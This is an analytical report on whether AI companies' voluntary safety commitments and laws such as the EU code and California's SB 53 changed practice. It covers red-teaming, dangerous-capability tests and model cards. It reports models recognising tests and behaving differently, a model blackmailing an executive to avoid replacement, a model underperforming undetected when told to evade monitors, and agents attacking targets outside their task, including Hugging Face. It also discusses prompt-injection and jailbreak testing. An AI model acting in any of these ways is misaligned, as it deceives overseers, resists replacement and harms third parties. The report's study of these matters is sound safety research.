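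Companies that signed earlier also scored higher, with the July 2023 signatories averaging 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. This largely repeats the pattern of higher scores among forum members, because all six signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. The two groups signed two months apart, and both had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies the White House approached first more than what the promises achieved.

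The two groups also signed slightly different texts. In September the White House changed the scope from models more powerful than any on the market to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. A company well behind the frontier could therefore come within scope by improving on its own best model.

### The highest and lowest scores

The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because Wang and colleagues credited the eight of 16 companies that make no models producing audio or images. Fourteen companies received full marks. The eight that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose standard records where a piece of media came from. Apple, which is not affiliated with the coalition, scored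 zero. Without the four indicators for this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the protection of model weights. Both the published and longer versions of their paper give 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which, as far as they know, does not develop frontier models. According to an appendix to the longer version, they gave it all three points on weight security by default. With those points, the companies met 11 of 48 possible indicators (22.9%), and without them they met eight (16.7%). The lower figure is the better guide, since Palantir's default points don't measure security.

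Eleven companies scored zero on that count. Anthropic described an insider-risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. None of the three met all the indicators.

A company that scored zero here might still guard its weights closely and say nothing about it, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that the others could say more without endangering themselves. Some of the companies that scored zero also largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should fit commitments to a company's role in the industry instead of asking the same of all 16.

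### The missing baseline

The scores describe the end of 2024 and have no baseline from before the promises, so a company that scored 80% may have improved or may have stood at 80% all along. The query to Perplexity also asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a company could earn points for actions taken in the six months before the first companies signed. Wang and colleagues recognise the gap, and recommend that signatories report on their actions six months after making a promise, partly to make clear whether they changed anything.

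The study also counts a missing document as a failure, although only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. Salesforce said it had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it received no point for internal red-teaming because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, and received no point for a similar reason. The study's total of seven companies that red-teamed internally therefore includes only those that documented it to the study's standard, and the true number was probably higher.

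In other cases the scoring was lenient. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores for public reports are easier to interpret, because a company that publishes no report for a model within scope has broken its promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only five reported safety evaluations, and five reported the results of adversarial testing. The standard was demanding. Nvidia, for example, published safety results for its model but received no point for safety evaluations because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even so, the companies disclosed most where disclosure helped them commercially,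 as one would expect if the promises had little effect of their own.

A few indicators do reflect new practices. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned another by agreeing to give the institute access to their models before and after release. The institute did not exist when the first companies signed, so these arrangements must have come later, and its creation looks like a more direct cause of them than the companies' promises. Membership of the consortium is also weak evidence that companies share information about risks, and Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members do.

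There appears to be no before-and-after study of the White House commitments, and none that compares the signatories with similar companies that did not sign. A researcher could attempt one by scoring archived company documents on the same 30 indicators and calculating:

effect of the promises = change in the signatories' average − change in the comparison group's average

Suppose adoption of the promised practices rose from 35% to 53% among signatories and from 20% to 35% among comparable companies. The promises could then account for about three points of the signatories' 18-point increase, and the rest would reflect whatever was changing practice across the industry.

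A good comparison group would be hard to find. Seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had not made the White House promises: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They could serve as a comparison, but only for the ten months before Seoul, because they then made a public promise too. Most are also based outside the United States and face different customers and laws.

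### What the companies said they had changed

Without a baseline, the main evidence of change is the companies' own accounts. In July 2024, a year after the first commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing results. The Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, says that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but that it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

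A company that answers such questions has good reason to list everything it has done since signing, whether or not the commitment prompted it. Eight signatories also published statements about their conduct, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues credited only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to report security faults, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

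Anthropic went furthest in comparing its actions with its promises, on a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done. The page lists the same risk assessment work under overlapping promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. This makes sense for the company, but it means that a single practice can appear as compliance with several instruments and cannot be credited to any one of them.

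At the first anniversary of the White House commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, 2024). Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report faults, but not jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

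Reviewers also disagreed about the same programme. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment because, they said, the bounty had expanded to cover model problems. They relied on an OpenAI document from 2023, so the two assessments probably differ in how they read the terms. The White House had not defined what a sufficient programme would include, so each reviewer had to decide.

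Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week and planned the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through, which is the gap between policy and practice that Bromley and Powell describe. Fergusson also complained that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies tested for or what they found, so he too had limited evidence for judging what the companies actually did.

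### From company documents to the EU code

By 2025, when regulators were writing rules for the AI industry, companies had already produced many safety documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared these documents with the safety and security section of the code's third draft, which contained 16 commitments divided into individual measures. For each measure, they collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

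The mapping makes it hard to argue that the code asked for things the industry had never considered, but it does not show that the industry was already complying. Stelling and colleagues say that they did not intend it as an indication of legal compliance, and a company may commit to less in a relevant passage than the measure requires. Five companies out of more than a dozen may also be a minority. A published passage is evidence of a policy, which the company may not carry out.

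The overlap also does not establish who influenced whom. Companies wrote some of these documents in response to governments, since the Seoul signatories had promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. But Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023, and the promises companies made to the White House that year did not include one. Most likely, one or two companies wrote frameworks first, governments at Seoul asked others to follow, and the European drafters then had examples to work from.

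Company practice may continue to shape the code now that it is in force. Several of its main requirements oblige providers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in safety and security. According to The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), neither the code nor the act settles which practices are state of the art. The memo recommends treating the term as a process that a broad group of experts advances. If regulators instead defined it as whatever the leading companies currently do, those companies would in effect set their own standard. The standard would rise when one of them improved its methods, but it would put little pressure on the leaders.

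### California's finding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks. The Legislature still saw a need for a law because, according to the same finding, not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

The act's operative text closely follows existing practice. A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. It must also explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The act lets a developer include the required transparency report in a system card or model card, so a company that already published a thorough card might need to add little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy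 and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Amendments brought the bill closer to what companies already did. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public reports. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, which suggests that parts of the industry expected it to impose real costs.

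Commentators differ on how many companies already met the standard. Brookings, a Washington think-tank, wrote that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already "claim to follow". Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote that only a few developers, such as Anthropic, followed them voluntarily, and that the law would compel transparency from laboratories that had not followed best practice, such as xAI. On either account, the law probably changed least at the companies with the best records, and any effect on published frameworks should be largest at developers that had disclosed little.

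The act also makes a voluntary document enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A company that drops a safeguard promised in its framework now risks a penalty as well as criticism.

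The law also imposes duties beyond the frameworks that the legislature described as existing practice. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. These duties are a better test of the law's effect than the frameworks, though much of the evidence will stay confidential. From January 2027 the office must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form.

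## Red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests

Testing should be the easiest of the practices governments have asked for in which to tell technical progress from procedural convergence, because others can check a test's result. But the rules differ greatly in how much they specify. The EU code has several pages on how to test a model, while California's law leaves almost every choice to the developer.

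Whichever rule applies, a developer preparing a release follows much the same steps. It chooses the risks to test for, finds testers, gives them time and access to the model, tries to draw out everything the model can do, and uses the results to decide whether to release it. The table compares what three texts require at each step: the White House commitments of 2023, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code, and SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

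| Step | White House commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Five areas, from weapons to bias | Four fixed risks, plus any others the provider identifies | Three kinds of catastrophe; the developer defines the thresholds |
| Testers | Company staff and independent experts | Qualified staff and independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The developer describes its use of third parties |
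| Access | Not specified | "Adequate", including the version with the fewest safeguards | Not specified |
| Time | Not specified | At least 20 business days, as an example | Not specified |
| Drawing out ability | Not specified | At least state-of-the-art methods | Not specified |
| Release decision | Not specified | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The developer describes how it reviews assessments before release |
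| Reporting | Procedures and results in public reports | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public summary of assessments, results and outside involvement |

### One test cycle

The EU code always requires tests for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. To guide the tests, the provider writes scenarios of how each harm could come about. If the scenario is a novice struggling with laboratory work, watching whether novices do better with the model's help is a better test than an exam on biology facts. SB 53 excludes information the public can already get elsewhere in substantially similar form. A California developer therefore has to judge what its model provides beyond a search engine, which is much harder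 than checking whether an answer is dangerous.

Under the code, testers should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, three years of relevant work or having developed a widely used test method would each indicate this. Outside evaluators must also be independent of the provider in finance, operations and management. A provider can do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. A provider can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk and explain itself to the AI Office.

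Access largely determines what testers can find. A model trained to refuse weapons questions will refuse the testers as well, so under the code, appropriate access may include a version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. Developers have reasons to limit this access, since an outsider could leak trade secrets or the model itself. During drafting, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that giving evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went "far beyond" existing norms. The final text kept the time, engineering support and computing budgets, but asked for "adequate" access.

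The complaint suggests that this part of the code went further than what companies were already doing. Outside reviewers have received anything from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The code's example of 20 days is therefore near the top of the existing range, but it is only an example, and a provider could argue that a shorter period suited its model.

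Results also depend on elicitation, since a model that fails when asked once may succeed when testers reword the request, give it software to use or let it try again. The code sets two minimum standards: testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. Allowing more attempts can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, then:

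probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The 67% figure is closer to the real danger only if the user could recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, records weapons-related tests scored over five attempts and hacking tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could generate.

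Refusals also make test results harder to interpret, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper bound. If a model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly and refused 30, the upper bound would be 70%. This is prudent, but a model that refuses more will appear more capable. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's scores on such tests came from this adjustment.

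The results must then reach whoever decides on the release. Signatories of the code may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. They must send the AI Office all the relevant results, an account of how they elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could use the samples to spot a badly run test, but the public gets at most a summary.

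SB 53 contains nothing comparable. Its section on frameworks and transparency reports, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), sets no test method, minimum time or standard of access. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". On this wording, it could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved, unless its own framework promised outside tests.

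### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, almost a year before the first companies signed the White House commitments. According to its March 2023 system card, there were more than 50 of them, from fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself, and found it ineffective at doing so. The group could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not test the version that OpenAI released. The EU code later included provisions meant to address such limits on access.

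In August 2023 about 2,200 people tested eight language models in 50-minute sessions at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and produced more than 17,000 conversations. The White House had announced the exercise in May, before the companies made their promises in July, so the promises cannot have caused it, although government interest surely helped. A large crowd is good at finding common faults such as false claims and biased answers, but 50 minutes is too short to establish whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

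The agreements with government institutes had a larger effect. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its American counterpart in August 2024. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that private firms lack. They also don't report to the developer, though they depended on its voluntary cooperation for access.

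By September 2026, the testing OpenAI reported for Astra involved several outside organisations. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, names AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds Gray Swan, a company that tests resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Programs had replaced people in much of the work of attacking the model. OpenAI used models such as its own GPT-Red to write hostile prompts automatically, and it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misbehaviour.

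Testing has clearly grown in scale, and outside testing has spread well beyond one company, but the time allowed for tests has not increased. GPT-4's outside testers had up to seven months, although they worked on early versions and probably not continuously, while OpenAI reportedly allowed a week for its internal tests of GPT-4o in 2024. Coverage was also patchy, as Wang and colleagues' low scores for red-teaming showed.

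It is too early to say whether the EU code changed this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' external testing with the code's clauses. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) signed the safety chapter, and the four that did not (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) could serve as a rough comparison group. But half of the models it covers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, came out before the act's duties began in August 2025. A fair test would compare the same companies' later models, but much of the evidence is in confidential reports to the AI Office.

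### Better tests, or only more of them

The 2023 White House text described red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies promised to advance it. In some respects they have. For Astra, OpenAI reported a test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This resembles a determined attacker much more closely than a list of fixed prompts does. The attackers also differed considerably from those OpenAI had used in training, so a good result is less likely to mean that the model had only learned to resist particular attacks.

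An average success rate can hide how much repeated attempts matter. Astra scored 99.79% on one measure of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, up from 96.23%. If each attempt were independent and had the average chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the older rate and 19% of the time at the newer one. The scores therefore understate both the improvement and the remaining risk.

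Other comparisons are less sound. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to defeat GPT models, and the company says it expects its earlier models to score lower. The set favours the newest model because it samples the weak points of older ones. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This helps show whether resistance generalises, but it does not remove the bias. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

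Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retired two of its tests for malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them, and created a harder set of everyday safety tests for similar reasons.

A perfect score on a dangerous-capability test is a clear warning that the model can do the tested task, but it does not show how much further the ability extends or whether the next model is more dangerous. A perfect score on a safety test is easier to misread, because it looks like success even if the attacks have become too easy. Developers therefore have to keep replacing tests, and after each replacement they cannot compare new scores with old ones to see whether safety has improved.

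Dangerous-capability tests have changed what at least one company does, so they are not always purely for show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety framework. OpenAI still released Astra, but it responded with stricter isolation, encryption of stored versions of the model and monitoring of everything it does. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. Some of these controls followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the company Hugging Face.

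### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if a model behaves in it as it would in real use, and language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test example as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92.

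There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This is a correlation, because the researchers sorted the cases by what the model wrote, and the scenes that looked more real may have differed in other ways.

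The problem grew during 2025. Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it might be in a test in 58% of its scenarios, against 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's system card. A simple model shows what this can do to a safety score. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at its true rate. Then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

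If both models had a true rate of 10%, the older would score 7.8% and the newer 4.2%. The published rate would fall by nearly half even though the models behaved no differently outside tests. The assumption is extreme, and a model might also misbehave more when it treats a scene as a game, but the example shows why a falling rate is weak evidence unless testers also report how often models recognised the test.

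In 2026 it became harder to measure whether models recognise tests. For Astra, OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", which covers only written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Astra's system card also reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A fall in recorded awareness could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it writes down less of what it recognises. OpenAI revised this part of the card six days after publication and removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion.

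When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. The result does not show that Astra does this without instruction, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But the result makes reading the model's reasoning a weaker defence against deliberate underperformance.

The EU code requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of model deception during tests. SB 53 makes a model's deception of its developer a reportable incident if it materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to find deception.

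### What a passed test can support

Such problems strengthen the case Seth and Sankarapu make against relying on behavioural tests alone. They call an assurance "fragile", though not necessarily false, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify the inference people draw from it.

To compare laws, they rank access to a model on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, a tester can only observe the model's behaviour. Higher levels add documents, then partial and full access to the model's internals, and the highest is access embedded in the state. For each law, they estimate the level its evidence presumes (A) and the level independent testers can currently get (V). The "audit gap" is the distance from V up to A. They rate the EU act's duties for the most advanced models amber, meaning that controlled access could close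 the gap. SB 53 gets the worst rating, red, because they think the access it presumes is not available to verifiers at scale.

The rating for SB 53 is disputable. The statute names evading a developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but it only requires the developer to assess such risks by its own methods and summarise the results, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may comply through self-attestation, and say their concern is whether anyone else could check the claim. On that reading, the law demands little, and the danger is that the public will read too much into a published summary. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that their ratings are partly judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text, including the EU duties and SB 53.

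One sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can help with a cyber-attack. Showing that it cannot is harder, because testers have to rule out that better elicitation would have succeeded or that the model was underperforming. A release decision usually rests on a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

One objection is that other industries rely on probabilistic evidence. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without proof that failure is impossible, and AI developers could similarly combine many behavioural tests into a structured argument for safety. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions in which they operate, while frontier AI has no comparable limits. Their point is fair, but it supports caution about any single method, including theirs.

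They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it risks replacing one fragile assurance with another. Evidence from inside a model can also mislead, since a probe may track a pattern that has little to do with the behaviour it seems to explain. They would therefore require three kinds of evidence together: a probe that detects the property, an experiment in which disabling parts of the model changes the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. In their proposed trial, an outside verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware, within a fixed compute limit such as one day on a single advanced chip, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

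They estimate that the simpler parts of this are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet fully feasible for frontier models with more than 400 billion. They would largely give up the position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

### Faults that testers found

A test that misses some faults is still useful if developers repair the ones it finds. In 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws. Combining these with a technique for hijacking the agent let them take over the computer systems it was using about 50% of the time. An attacker could also have impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI's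 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) states that the company repaired the flaws within one business day of the report.

That case comes close to passing the outcome test, since outsiders found a specific weakness and the developer fixed it. Government also deserves some credit. No law required the testing, but the institute exists because of public policy, and its agreement with OpenAI gave it access.

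OpenAI made a larger change after the Hugging Face break-in, building a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it doesn't have permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards and Astra in none. OpenAI itself wrote the test, trained the model and reported the score. It later added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even in the tested setting, the strength of the evidence from a 0% score depends on the number of trials. Zero failures in n independent runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, or 3% after 100 runs.

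AISI got a very different result on a related question when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other systems rely on) against targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Futurum Group adds that some out-of-scope actions occurred even when the testers had explicitly stated the limits.

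The two results do not strictly contradict each other. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is the better hacker, so part of its higher rate may reflect skill rather than a greater tendency to exceed its limits. But OpenAI's test alone would suggest that the company had eliminated the fault, while AISI's alone would suggest that the fault had grown worse.

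## Model cards, system cards and transparency reports

Outsiders could compare OpenAI's test of unauthorised attacks with AISI's only because both results became public. For most tests, the public knows only what the developer discloses, usually in a model card. Model cards were originally much more modest than the reports companies now publish with frontier models.

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each released model to come with a short document stating its purpose, the data its developers had used and how well it worked under different conditions. They put most emphasis on reporting results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group. Their example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs gave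 error rates for younger and older women and men. Such a card helps people decide whether to use a model for a particular job.

Model cards spread through Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models and datasets. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the site made the card a text file on each model's page after Mitchell's group moved there. The sections on bias, risks and limitations remained optional, and developers often wrote little in them.

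### What developers must now write down

The EU code's transparency chapter comes with a standard form for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Providers fill in the model's size, architecture, licence and intended uses. They describe where the training data came from, how they checked it for illegal content and bias, and how much computing and energy the training took. They also explain how they trained the model, including what it is "designed to optimise for", and why they made their main design choices. The recommended lengths for these answers total only about 3,000 words.

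Different readers get different versions of the form. The AI Office can learn the amount of computing to two significant figures, national authorities can learn it to the nearest power of ten, and companies that build products on the model do not get the figure at all. These companies receive their part of the form without asking, while the authorities see theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and the public has no right to any of it.

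Providers must also publish a separate summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for it. Providers list their sources by type (public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data) and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Free open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from the documentation form but not from this summary.

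California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on a new model with seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers above the revenue threshold must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety framework. They must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

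| Subject | Model card as proposed in 2019 | EU documentation form | EU training-data summary | SB 53 transparency report | SB 53 internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Public | Authorities on request; business customers get part | Public | Public | State emergency office, in confidence |
| Timing | With the model | Kept up to date | With the model | At or before release | Normally every three months |
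| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, by type of source | No | No |
| Computing and energy | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training method | Briefly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test results | By group and condition | No | No | Catastrophic risks only | Catastrophic risks only |
| Outside evaluators | No | No | No | Extent of their involvement | Not specified |

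According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the main difference is that California requires developers to disclose information publicly, while the EU requires them to report to regulators. European regulators can therefore learn far more about a model than Californians can, including through the confidential safety reports that providers of the most advanced models send to the AI Office.

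California's list is narrower than some summaries suggest. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a report on the model's "capabilities, limitations" and safety assessments. The statute has no general requirement to report capabilities or limitations, and it does not require the results for each group that Mitchell and her colleagues cared about most. It also does not require developers to publish how much computing they used, even though the law applies only above a certain amount. Outsiders have to estimate it, as CSIS did.

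### GPT-6 Astra and the Californian list

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra show how the requirements compare with what a leading company publishes. The table covers the four summaries SB 53 requires of large developers, some of what OpenAI added, and subjects the law leaves out. The table assumes that Astra exceeds the computing threshold, which is likely, since outside estimates put OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 above it.

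| Item | Under SB 53 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | Required | Dangerous-capability tests |
| Results | Required | A "Critical" rating for hacking ability |
| Outside evaluators | Required | Gray Swan's tests of resistance to malicious instructions |
| Steps under the safety framework | Required | Stricter isolation, encryption of stored versions, monitoring |
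| Everyday safety and health questions | Added | Scores, some of them later corrected |
| Written reasoning about graders and monitors | Added | Measurements, later revised |
| Attacks on targets outside the task | Largely added | Astra's rate compared with its predecessor's |
| Training data, computing and energy | Missing from the law's list | No duty to publish under SB 53 |

OpenAI published much more than the minimum, and much of what makes the card useful to researchers is voluntary. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish the everyday safety scores, and a company in a hurry could drop them without breaking the law.

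Another limit of SB 53 is that it sets when a report must appear but does not require developers to correct it later. Its ban on materially false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover an honest mistake in a test. So OpenAI's decision to correct its card in public is better evidence of its own practice than of the law's effect.

### Late and missing documents

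In 2025 several leading developers released models without a model card or system card, or published the card only later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card on 20 August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but the results were not public.

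Google's explanation would be harder to use under SB 53. A developer must publish its report before or when it makes a new frontier model available for others to use. The law has no exception for experimental releases, only for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and that exception would be hard to apply to a chatbot open to the public. OpenAI's explanation might still work, because the duty depends on the computing threshold and OpenAI had not published a computing figure for GPT-4.1.

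The gap is larger for updated models. A developer must publish a report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but the statute does not define the term. It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to count. A company that improves its models through frequent small updates could set a high threshold. The law limits this freedom only by requiring the company to follow its published rule.

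The summaries of training data required in the EU were missing on a larger scale. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched developers' websites, model pages and technical reports in January 2026, five months after the duty began for new models. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models by then. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply.

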